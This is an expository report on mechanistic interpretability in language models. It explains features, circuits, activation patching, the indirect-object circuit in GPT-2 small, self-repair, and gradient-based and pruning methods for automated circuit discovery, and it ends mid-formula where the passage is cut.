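# Circuits and Features in Language Models and How Claims About Them Are Tested

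## What features, circuits and explanations are in a language model

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a neural network does by describing the computations inside it. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text so far. Its developers design the training procedure, but training sets the weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine the model's predictions. Nobody knows in advance what any of those weights will do. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the work to trying to reconstruct a program's readable source code from its compiled binary.

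In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it. An explanation is then a hypothesis about the network's parts that other people can check.

Most of what follows can be explained with one small example. A competent model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" and "The key to the cabinet" with "is". The noun closest to the verb, "cabinet", is singular in both, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would get the first one wrong.

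Some other ways of studying this behaviour take less work. Input attribution methods, also called saliency methods, score how much each input word influenced the output, and a good one should give "keys" a high score. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, point out that these methods use only inputs and outputs and give little or no insight into the mechanism between them. One can also read the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before answering. That text is itself an output, and Sharkey and colleagues cite several experiments in which it did not entirely match the process behind the answer. A model could output the schoolbook rule of agreement even if its weights implement a different method. The real method may also be one that no person would have guessed. For example, a small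 network trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic) used Fourier transforms, which researchers worked out only afterwards.

### One forward pass

Most current language models are transformers, and a forward pass is one run of a text through such a model. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens. Common words are single tokens, and other words are split into fragments. "The keys to the cabinet" becomes five tokens. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, and the model uses that number to look up a row of an embedding matrix. That row is the starting vector for the token's position. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) walks through this process in Pythia-70m, a small open model with a vocabulary of 50,304 entries, where "The" is number 510.

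From there on the vector is called the residual stream: the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. In pythia-1b, a larger model of the same family, it has 2,048 coordinates and goes through 16 layers. Each layer has an attention block, made of 8 heads, and an MLP block (for multilayer perceptron). Both compute something from the stream and add the result back:

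*stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output*

An attention head moves information between positions. Three weight matrices turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. The head takes the dot product of the current position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and a softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to one. The head then sums the values using those weights, and an output matrix maps the sum back into the residual stream. The queries and keys determine which positions the information comes from, and the value and output matrices determine what the head copies. Because only attention moves information between positions, the information that the word "keys" is plural must pass through at least one head to reach the position of "cabinet", where the model predicts the verb.

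An MLP block works on each position separately. In pythia-1b it expands the 2,048 coordinates to 8,192, applies a nonlinear function to each, and contracts the result back to 2,048. In this report, a neuron is one of the 8,192 coordinates after the nonlinear function is applied. The model's 16 layers have 131,072 neurons in total.

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. For any two tokens the total cancels out, which leaves a useful identity:

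*log p("are") − log p("is") = logit("are") − logit("is")*

The right-hand side is the logit difference, the score for the correct next token minus the score for a chosen wrong one. Researchers like this measure because it isolates the choice they care about. For example, it stays the same if a change makes every verb more likely by the same factor.

### The model as a graph

Each layer adds to the residual stream without overwriting it, so the final vector is the starting embedding plus the outputs of every head and MLP block. In pythia-1b, this sum has 145 terms at each position: one embedding, 128 heads and 16 MLP blocks. Unembedding is a matrix multiplication, so the logit difference also splits into 145 contributions, if we ignore biases and the rescaling steps (layer normalisation).

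A head in the middle of the model, say in layer 13, also takes in the sum of what the embedding and the earlier layers wrote, which can be split by source. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a graph, with the parts as nodes and an edge from each part to every later part that can read its output. An edge may skip many layers. Elhage and colleagues describe such edges with "virtual weights", the product of one layer's output weights and a later layer's input weights, which measure how much of the earlier layer's output the later layer reads.

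"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" multiplies out the whole computation of attention-only models into a sum of end-to-end paths. The shortest path runs straight from embedding to unembedding and can only capture which token tends to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack". The models had at most two layers and no MLP blocks, and the paper calls the missing MLPs a major weakness. When a path contains a nonlinearity, the effect of one input depends on the others, so multiplying the weights no longer gives the path's effect on the output. The model's computational graph still shows which components can influence which others, but experiments are needed to find out which edges matter on a given input.

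### Features and circuits

The programme goes back to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay about image models that put forward three claims, which it described as deliberately speculative. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions, meaning weighted combinations of neurons in a layer. The second is that features connect through weights to form circuits, which people can study rigorously. The third, named universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. The essay's best example was a family of neurons in the vision network InceptionV1 that respond to curves, each at its own orientation. *Zoom In* supported this example with seven lines of argument, including a version of the detector with weights set by hand. Its evidence for universality, which it described as anecdotal,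 was that curve detectors and one other low-level feature recurred in several vision networks.

Researchers have since used the term "feature" more loosely. The 2020 glossary defines a feature as any scalar function of the input. Rai and colleagues define it as a human-interpretable property of the input that is encoded in the model's activations, which are the numbers or vectors the model computes while processing that input. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that there is no satisfying formal definition. This report uses "feature" for a property of the input or of the computation that the model represents internally, often as a direction in activation space. One possible feature is that the subject of a sentence is plural.

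Features often share neurons. A neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things is called polysemantic. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues found no subtle property that the three share. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections between meanings. Attention heads can be polysemantic too. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that models represent more features than they have dimensions.

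A circuit is a small subgraph of the model's computation that is claimed to produce a given behaviour. In 2020 the nodes were features. Work on language models soon widened the term to include graphs of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, largely because the architecture already defines these parts, while features have to be found first. This report calls heads and blocks components. Two circuits for the same behaviour may therefore look quite different because they use different nodes.

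### Three claims about "is" and "are"

The claim that a model "represents grammatical number" could mean that a researcher can decode number from the activations, that the model uses this information, or that the model runs a particular algorithm on it. Researchers easily switch between these meanings in their papers, but each meaning needs its own evidence.

The standard way to test whether a property can be decoded from a model's activations is to train a probe, a simple classifier, to detect it from labelled examples. For example, researchers can collect activations at many singular and plural nouns and check whether a probe can tell them apart. But the probe may have only memorised which words are plural. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts that researchers addressed this by introducing control tasks, which assign random labels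 to word types. If a probe learns the random labels just as well, its success on the real labels reveals little about the model.

Even a clean probing result doesn't show that the model uses the information. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) criticizes most earlier work on number for leaving this question open. Solinsky and Pakhomov later found that some features that mark plural nouns in Pythia-70m have no effect on the verb when altered. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in vision transformers that count objects. It found final-layer activations from which a probe reads the count accurately although they no longer affect the prediction, and middle-layer activations that can flip the prediction although probes recover little from them.

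*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studied a 160M-parameter model that, at one point in training, did worse than chance at choosing between two names. A direction in the model's activations encoded whether a name had already appeared. If that direction caused the errors, removing it should have improved accuracy. Instead, accuracy fell from 0.317 to 0.230 as the experimenters subtracted more of it. The direction did affect the output, but in the opposite way from what the hypothesis predicted.

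To show that a model uses a feature or component, one has to change it and measure the effect on the output. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) tested subject-verb agreement in pythia-1b this way. They measured the log-probability of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one, which equals the difference between their logits. In the intact model this difference averages 3.48, so the correct verb is typically about 32 times as likely as the wrong one. When they replaced the activations of 18 selected neurons and one attention head with averages, the difference fell by 78%, to 0.76, leaving the correct verb roughly twice as likely. When they instead inserted the activations from the partner sentence ("key" for "keys"), the difference became −2.29, making the wrong verb about ten times as likely as the correct one. This shift is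 83% of the one produced by swapping the noun itself.

This is good evidence of use, though the researchers built the circuit partly by hand and say it is not the complete mechanism. At least one other head carries some of the number signal, and the circuit failed on sentences with an added adverb.

The strongest claim describes the **algorithm** the parts carry out. Yao and colleagues propose that ten of the neurons strengthen the number signal at the subject, the head carries it to the last position along nearly a single dimension, and the other eight neurons adjust the verb. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) gives a similar outline with features as nodes, in which features that detect the subject's number in early layers feed features that promote verb number in later ones.

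The model might mark singular and plural with two distinct values, which linguists call a binary feature, or it might mark only the plural and treat everything else as singular, which they call a privative feature. Both would produce the same verbs in ordinary text. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that removing the plural features from a plural subject made the model produce singular verbs, while the corresponding singular features had less effect. They concluded that Pythia-70m marks number privatively, and they report similar results in two larger models. The subject neurons in Yao and colleagues' circuit are consistent with this, since they activate strongly on plural nouns and respond to singular nouns much as they do to words that aren't nouns. *Analysing Neural Language Models* (2019) had earlier concluded that a recurrent network treated singular as the default and needed explicit evidence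 from the subject to produce a plural verb.

The question is still open, because *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) describes a Gemma model in which one head writes subject number along a single direction. A neuron that reads this direction promotes plural verbs when its activation is positive and singular verbs when it is negative, which looks binary. A missing plural mark early in the model may turn into a negative value later, in which case both descriptions are right about different layers, but someone would have to show this in a single model.

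"Find the subject and copy its number" doesn't fully describe what pythia-1b does. The model gets about 95% of the sentence pairs fully right, and its errors come when the noun between the subject and the verb differs in number from the subject, which suggests that a noun like "cabinet" sometimes interferes. Generalising from a few sentences is also risky. One of Solinsky and Pakhomov's features seemed to track plural nouns for humans, such as "children", and another affected the verb only if other words came between the subject and the verb.

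A model can also keep the same algorithm while the heads that carry it out change. Yao and colleagues studied one training run of pythia-1b and ten of the smaller pythia-410m. In every run, the three most important heads for agreement soon after the model had learned the task were not the same three at the end of training, although its accuracy barely changed. If universality holds for agreement, it probably holds more for the algorithm than for any particular head.

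### No answer key

Nobody writes a trained model's algorithm by hand, so no source code can settle a dispute such as the one over binary and privative number in pythia-1b. Researchers know the true explanation only when they set a toy network's weights themselves, compile a known program into weights, or train a network in a way that forces it to use a chosen algorithm. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) uses sequences of nested brackets for a related reason, since one can compute the correct mechanism for them explicitly.

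The plausibility of an explanation is weak evidence that it is correct. Sharkey and colleagues describe work on the language model BERT in which annotators read the texts that most strongly activated a given direction and assigned it very different meanings depending on the dataset. People can also find convincing explanations for directions chosen at random, and research groups have published incompatible accounts of the same phenomenon. Sharkey and colleagues say in their review that the field has commonly mistaken hypotheses for conclusions.

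Olah and colleagues noted in 2020 that interpretability had no shared way of evaluating results, and proposed judging them by the standard of natural science. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when the weights change. In language models, researchers more often alter activations than weights, because they can do this during a single forward pass and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

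## Activation patching and a circuit traced by hand

Yao and colleagues used activation patching when they inserted activations from the "key" sentence into the "keys" sentence. In activation patching, a researcher copies an activation from one run of a model into another and measures the change in output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list other names for the technique, including causal tracing, interchange intervention and causal mediation analysis.

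Patching starts from two prompts that differ in one respect. Suppose the clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" gives a corrupted prompt of the same length, whose correct continuation is "John". The procedure is then:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
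2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference, here logit("Mary") − logit("John").
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of one attention head, with the value saved in step 1. The later layers compute as usual.
4. Record the new logit difference, then repeat step 3 for the next activation.

Patching each activation requires another forward pass, so in large models researchers often estimate the effects with gradients instead. They can patch anything from the whole residual stream at one position down to a single neuron, and usually start with the larger components.

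To compare results across prompts, researchers put the logit difference on a common scale:

*recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)*

Suppose the logit difference is +3 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupted prompt and +1 after the patch. The recovery is (1 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.6, so patching this activation closes 60% of the gap between the two runs. A score below 0 means the patch pushed the model further from the clean answer. Scores for different components don't have to add up to 1, because patching an early component also changes every later one that reads from it.

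The formula also works with probabilities, but logits are usually the better choice. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of letter counting, prefers logits because they vary more smoothly. Zhang and Nanda (2023) found a more serious problem with probabilities in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. On corrupted prompts like the one above, the probability of the original answer averaged only 0.03. No patch could lower it by more than that, so the probability metric missed a head that was working against the right answer. Logit differences can also mislead, because a patch that only damages the model tends to lower the wrong answer's logit, which looks like recovery. For this reason, it's worth checking the two logits separately.

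### Sufficient and necessary

Copying clean activations into a corrupted run, as above, is called denoising. It tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into a clean run and tests whether the original activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour. If a noising patch lowers the logit difference from +3 to +1, it has removed 2 of the 5 points, or 40%.

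Noising and denoising can pick out different components. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when it receives both words. Noising finds the head and the neuron, since breaking either one breaks the completion. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring the head still leaves "Peace" corrupted. Restoring the neuron is sufficient only because its saved activation already reflects clean versions of everything before it, so the earlier components still matter.

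The pattern reverses if either of two parts can do the job alone, an arrangement that real models also contain. Noising one part has no effect while the other still works, but denoising either one restores the behavior.

### Three kinds of ablation

Ablation asks what happens without a component, and the answer depends on what replaces its output.

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. Zero has no special meaning inside a model, and later layers may rely on the component's usual output as a constant. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of prompts, which preserves whatever is the same in all of them and removes what varies. But the average of many names' vectors may be a vector that no name produces. Resample ablation inserts the component's output on another prompt, so it is a form of noising. That output occurred in a real run, though perhaps never together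 with the current run's other activations. Results also vary with the prompt drawn, so experimenters average over several.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured one side effect of ablating a late head in Pythia-160M. They took the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most to the correct prediction and checked whether removing it shrank the residual stream. Zero ablation shrank the stream on all of these tokens, mean ablation on 98.75%, and resample ablation on 90.66%. Shrinking the stream changes the logits even if no other component responds.

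### Path patching

Ordinary patching changes everything downstream of a component. If patching head A changes the output, A may write to the output directly, or it may act through a later head B. Path patching separates these cases by changing only what one part, the receiver, gets from another, the sender. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced it as a method with four forward passes:

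1. Run the original prompt and save all activations.
2. Run a second prompt, with the relevant information removed, and save those too.
3. Run the original prompt with every head fixed at its original output, except the sender, which gets its output from the second prompt. Record the input that the receiver would now get.
4. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the receiver's input to the recorded one, and measure the logit difference.

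Since the third pass holds all the other heads fixed, the change can't reach the receiver through them. It can still pass through MLP blocks, which the method recomputes, so a "direct" connection here means one that passes through no other attention head. The receiver can be a head's query, key or value, or the final residual stream if the goal is to find which heads affect the logits directly.

### The indirect-object circuit

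Wang and colleagues used path patching to explain how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. They called the task indirect object identification, since the missing word names the person who receives the drink. They believed their analysis was the largest attempt at the time to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour of a language model from end to end, and it became a standard test case for later methods.

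The researchers generated sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names, each a single token. Across 100,000 sentences, the right name's logit exceeded the subject's by an average of 3.56 and was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time. This compares only the two names, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts the same model's accuracy at about 80%, presumably because some other word can outrank both.

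A simple rule solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues proposed that 26 heads in seven classes carry it out. For the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the classes are:

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | "went" | first "John" | records that "John" came just before |
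| Duplicate token | 3 | second "John" | first "John" | signals the repetition and its position |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | "went" | produces the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | "to" | second "John" | lowers the name movers' attention to "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | "to" | "Mary" | raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | "to" | "Mary" | lowers the logit of "Mary" |
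| Backup name mover | 8 | "to" | varies | mostly copies names once the name movers are gone |

The researchers found these heads by working backwards from the output. They first patched the path from each head to the logits, using activations from sentences with three unrelated names. Only a few late heads had much effect. Patching three of them sharply lowered the logit difference, and the researchers called these three name movers. On average, the name movers put 0.59 of their attention on the correct name.

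That could still have been a coincidence of these sentences, so Wang and colleagues tested whether the heads copy names. They took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP block, multiplied it by a head's value and output matrices, and unembedded the result. The original name was among the five highest logits in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, which raised the logit difference when patched, passed the same test with the sign reversed. The researchers called these heads negative name movers and speculated that they hedge the model's predictions, which would reduce the training penalty for confident mistakes.

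The researchers next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". A head's query determines what it attends to, so the researchers patched paths into the name movers' queries and found four S-inhibition heads. Patching all four paths at once moved attention from "Mary" towards the first "John".

The S-inhibition heads could be passing on which name is repeated, or where it first stood. To separate these signals, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which one or both were changed. A simple sum fits the results with a mean error of 7% of the baseline:

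*logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal*

Each signal counts as +1 when intact and −1 when reversed, and the name signal counts as 0 when it comes from an unrelated name. With both reversed, the predicted sum is −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model then preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". Position has the larger coefficient, so GPT-2 small mostly passes along the position of the repeated name, which one wouldn't guess from the rule "discard the name that occurs twice".

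Wang and colleagues traced paths into the S-inhibition heads' values and found the duplicate token heads and induction heads. They then patched paths into the induction heads' keys and found the previous token heads that induction heads rely on. Induction heads were already known to continue repeated sequences. If "A B" occurred earlier and "A" appears again, they attend to "B" and raise its logit. In this circuit, however, their output serves as a position signal. Wang and colleagues didn't work out how, and they didn't explain the S-inhibition heads' attention patterns.

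### What the 87% figure means

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all heads outside it with averages from the three-name sentences, computed separately for each template to preserve the grammar. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

The 87% is weaker evidence for the circuit than it sounds, for two reasons. First, Wang and colleagues left every MLP block in place, and the model can't do the task if all the MLPs after the first layer are removed, so the 87% reflects the 26 heads plus a large unexplained part of the network. Second, a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup or negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit did. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that leaving out harmful heads can offset leaving out helpful ones, so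 a good score doesn't show that a circuit is complete. When Wang and colleagues searched for gaps in their circuit, they found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the model very differently, by up to 3.09 in logit difference.

The account made a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, repeating the right answer should confuse it. When the researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the gift, so that both names occurred twice, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added text alone didn't cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit. The circuit also doesn't fully explain the errors, since the S-inhibition heads also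 attend to the second "Mary", a pattern absent from the original sentences. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examines more broadly whether circuits explain a model's mistakes, using the published groups of heads as its reference.

### Backup heads and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, which had contributed little before, now accounted for much of the answer, and one negative name mover began to help. Path patching had found the original name movers because it holds the other heads fixed, so those eight couldn't compensate. An ordinary ablation would have suggested that the three heads hardly mattered.

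The researchers guessed that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so could reward models that work with parts missing. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. Dropout may still contribute in GPT-2, but it can't be the general cause. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues ablated whole attention layers on 1,209 factual prompts. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the model, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of this came from other attention layers contributing more, and some from late MLP blocks suppressing the top answer less.

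Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair beyond such narrow tasks by ablating single heads in several model families on general text. They compared a head's direct effect, what its own output adds to the correct token's logit, with the actual change in that logit after ablation. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have repaired the other 0.3. Many late heads showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied widely from token to token, and sometimes ablation even improved the prediction.

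Layer normalisation causes part of this effect, without any other component compensating. Before unembedding, it divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the division enlarges everything that remains, including other components' support for the correct token. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

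Another part comes from late neurons that partly cancel earlier outputs. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron that reads the head's output subtracts 0.7. Ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.3, because the neuron also stops subtracting. This can look as if the neuron actively compensates for the missing head.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works like this. They studied four language models judging statements true or false, where one or two neurons carried about half of the effect on the verdict. They moved these neurons' activations in steps from the value on a true statement to the value on its false partner, or the reverse, instead of deleting the neurons. Most of the downstream parts they tested changed along a nearly straight line, whereas a backup that switched on only after a failure should stay flat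 at first and then jump. Of the 81 parts, 52 were what they call counterweights, which reliably contributed less to the verdict the stronger the main signal was. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads their method could reach fitted the same pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

This is a simpler explanation than a dedicated repair system, and the straight lines are good evidence against a sudden switch. The evidence for a single mechanism is weaker, because it comes mostly from one task and three of the ten reachable heads in GPT-2 didn't fit. Rushing and Nanda also suggest that the backup heads and the name movers may respond to the same cue, which the name movers usually remove because they come earlier. They found that the backup heads copy names on ordinary text even with nothing ablated. When given the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup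 heads started copying names in the indirect-object task too. A gradual version of this process could also produce a straight line, so the two explanations may be compatible.

Whatever the cause, researchers can't infer a component's importance directly from the effect of ablating it. Repair is usually incomplete, so ablating an important head still tends to have a noticeable effect, but researchers may leave a borderline head out of a circuit only because other components compensate for its loss especially well.

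### What the prompts can reveal

Patching finds only the parts of the model that handle the difference between the two prompts. In the example about Mary and John, replacing the second "John" with "Mary" changes both the identity and the position of the right answer. Exchanging the two names throughout changes the identity but not the position. Replacing the second "John" with "Alice" removes the repetition. None of these comparisons will reveal heads that only recognise that a name should come next, because a name fits in every prompt.

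Zhang and Nanda tested how much such choices matter by searching for the indirect-object heads again. When they corrupted the second mention of the subject, patching detected only one of the three name movers. When they corrupted the first two names instead, almost every variant of the method found all three. The heads detected in the first experiment all belonged to the published circuit, which is some evidence for it, but patching single heads with one kind of corruption would have found only some of the circuit's heads.

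Zhang and Nanda also compared swapping names with adding random noise to the embeddings. On clean prompts, the name movers put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. With noise, they split their attention between the names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' values recovered all of the logit difference with swapped names, but only about half with noise. The noise had apparently disrupted the mechanism as well as removing information. In a separate experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a peak in the middle MLP layers two to five times as high as swapped facts did. They don't call the higher peak an illusion, but they recommend swapping tokens where possible.

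Copying activations between prompts requires matched pairs, which limits the behaviours researchers can study. The two prompts need the same number of tokens, with corresponding words in the same places, or the copied activations end up at the wrong positions. This is why Wang and colleagues used only single-token names, places and objects. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score answers, takes its pairs from preference data, where each prompt comes with a preferred and a rejected answer. When the two answers differ in length, the library copies activations only over the positions they share. If no pair is available, it offers zero ablation, with a warning that this takes the model outside its normal range.

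## Automated circuit discovery

Wang and colleagues decided by hand which paths to patch when they traced the indirect-object circuit. A program could instead patch every connection, or edge, and keep the ones that matter, but there are too many of them. GPT-2 small has only 158 nodes (144 heads, 12 MLP blocks, the input and the output), but nearly every node feeds all the later ones, and researchers usually treat a head's query, key and value as separate inputs. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges, so testing each one on 100 prompts would take more than three million runs of the model. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) gives 3.88 million for CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model for writing code, and each run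 of that model is also much slower.

The algorithms below all start from pairs of clean and corrupted prompts and a graph of the model. The nodes are usually attention heads and MLP blocks, but they can be single neurons or the latents (learned units) of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained on the model's activations. Removing an edge means giving the receiving node the sender's output from the corrupted prompt while leaving the sender's other edges unchanged.

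### ACDC: removing edges one at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which starts from the whole graph and works backwards from the output:

1. Pick a node and temporarily remove one of its incoming edges.
2. Run what remains and compare its next-token probabilities with the full model's. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they move apart.
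3. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.
4. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, then move on to earlier nodes.

In symbols, ACDC removes an edge *e* if

*KL(model ‖ circuit without e) − KL(model ‖ circuit) < τ*

The output is a subgraph, and a higher τ makes it smaller. In one test, GPT-2 small completed sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and all 68 belonged to the circuit that researchers had found by hand.

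ACDC is slow because each test takes a forward pass. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) counted between 3,401 and 19,940 passes per behaviour in GPT-2 small, and the search starts over for every behaviour.

ACDC's greedy search also has trouble with redundancy. If two edges carry the same signal and either is enough, ACDC removes whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other. The order of testing therefore decides which edge ends up in the circuit. Conmy and colleagues found that the order changed the result in one of their experiments. ACDC also tends to miss heads that work against the right answer, like the negative name movers. If the metric is the logit difference, removing such a head improves the score, so ACDC discards it. With KL divergence, it recovered these heads only at very small thresholds.

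The choice of replacement activation also affects the result. On two toy transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros but did poorly with activations from corrupted prompts, which are usually preferred.

### EAP: estimating every patch from gradients

Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids testing the edges individually. A gradient gives the change in the metric per unit of a very small change in an activation, and one backward pass through the model computes the gradients at all nodes. If the metric changed along a straight line, multiplying the gradient by the full size of the patch would give the patch's effect exactly. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, therefore score the edge from node *u* to node *v* as

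*score(u → v) = (corrupted output of u − clean output of u) · gradient of the metric at the input of v*

where the dot is a dot product. EAP needs one forward pass on the corrupted prompt, plus one forward and one backward pass on the clean prompt. Every score is then a product of vectors that are already in memory. The output is a ranking of all edges, usually by absolute score.

The estimates can be far off. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between EAP scores and the effects of real patches (R² = 0.27), and the scores were on average about twice as large as they should have been. For the edges with the most inflated scores, moving the activation towards its corrupted value changed the metric quickly at first and then more slowly until it levelled off, so the initial slope exaggerated the total effect.

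Saturation produces the opposite error. Suppose the metric is min(*a*, 1), which rises with an activation *a* up to 1 and is flat above that, and suppose the clean value of *a* is 3 and the corrupted value is 0. Patching lowers the metric from 1 to 0, so the true change is −1. But the slope at *a* = 3 is 0, so EAP estimates the change as (0 − 3) × 0 = 0. It would rank this edge as irrelevant although the whole metric depends on it.

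For the same reason, EAP can't use KL divergence as its metric. Before any patch, the model's output distribution is compared with itself, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero and all its gradients are zero.

### EAP-IG: averaging gradients along a path

Hanna and colleagues address saturation with integrated gradients, a technique researchers developed for scoring input words. It averages the gradient over a path between the corrupted and clean values. In the example, the slope is 1 for the first third of the path from 0 to 3 and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1/3. The estimated change is therefore (0 − 3) × 1/3 = −1, which equals the true change.

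In a real model, their method, EAP-IG, blends the input embeddings of the two prompts in *m* steps, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients:

*score(u → v) = (corrupted output of u − clean output of u) · average gradient at the input of v over the m blends*

The input and output are otherwise the same as for EAP, and the method takes about *m* times as much compute. Hanna and colleagues use five steps. In the toy example, only one of five evenly spaced points (0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3) has a slope of 1, so the estimate would be −0.6, much better than 0 but still not exact. Blending the inputs also doesn't move each inner activation along a straight line. *Sparse Feature Circuits* blends the outputs of nodes instead, which Hanna and colleagues found to be slower and about as good.

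EAP-IG works with KL divergence because the gradients on blended inputs aren't zero. It still scores each edge as if the others stayed in place, and it struggles when many parts of the model jointly produce a behaviour. Khadka aimed for a faithfulness of 0.9, where 1 means the circuit's predictions match the full model's. With scores based on a task metric, EAP-IG reached this target with 100 edges on the task about years, but needed 2,000 for Python documentation and fell just short with 3,000 on a simple logic puzzle.

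### RelP: freezing the nonlinearities

Relevance patching keeps EAP's formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. The idea is to treat each nonlinear step as multiplication by a fixed number, namely its output divided by its input in the clean run:

*score = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · propagated coefficient*

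With these ratios frozen, one backward pass yields all the coefficients, so RelP takes about as much compute as EAP. In the saturation example, the ratio is min(3, 1)/3 = 1/3, and the score is (0 − 3) × 1/3 = −1. This score is exact because the corrupted value is 0. If it were 0.5, the true change would be −0.5 and a full path average would also give −0.5, but the frozen ratio would give (0.5 − 3) × 1/3, or about −0.83. RelP avoids the false zero but can misjudge the size of an effect when the ratio differs between the two prompts.

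*RelP* (2025) compares estimates from RelP and attribution patching with the effects of real patches on 100 indirect-object prompts in eight models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. RelP's estimates were closer, especially for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Researchers have also applied RelP to single neurons.

### Edge pruning: learning which edges to keep

Bhaskar and colleagues give every edge a mask value *z* between 0 and 1 and train these values by gradient descent while the model's own weights stay fixed. Each node *i* receives a mixture:

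*input of i = sum over earlier nodes j of [z × current output of j + (1 − z) × corrupted output of j]*

At *z* = 1 the edge is intact, and at *z* = 0 it is fully patched. Training minimises

*KL divergence from the full model + λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²*

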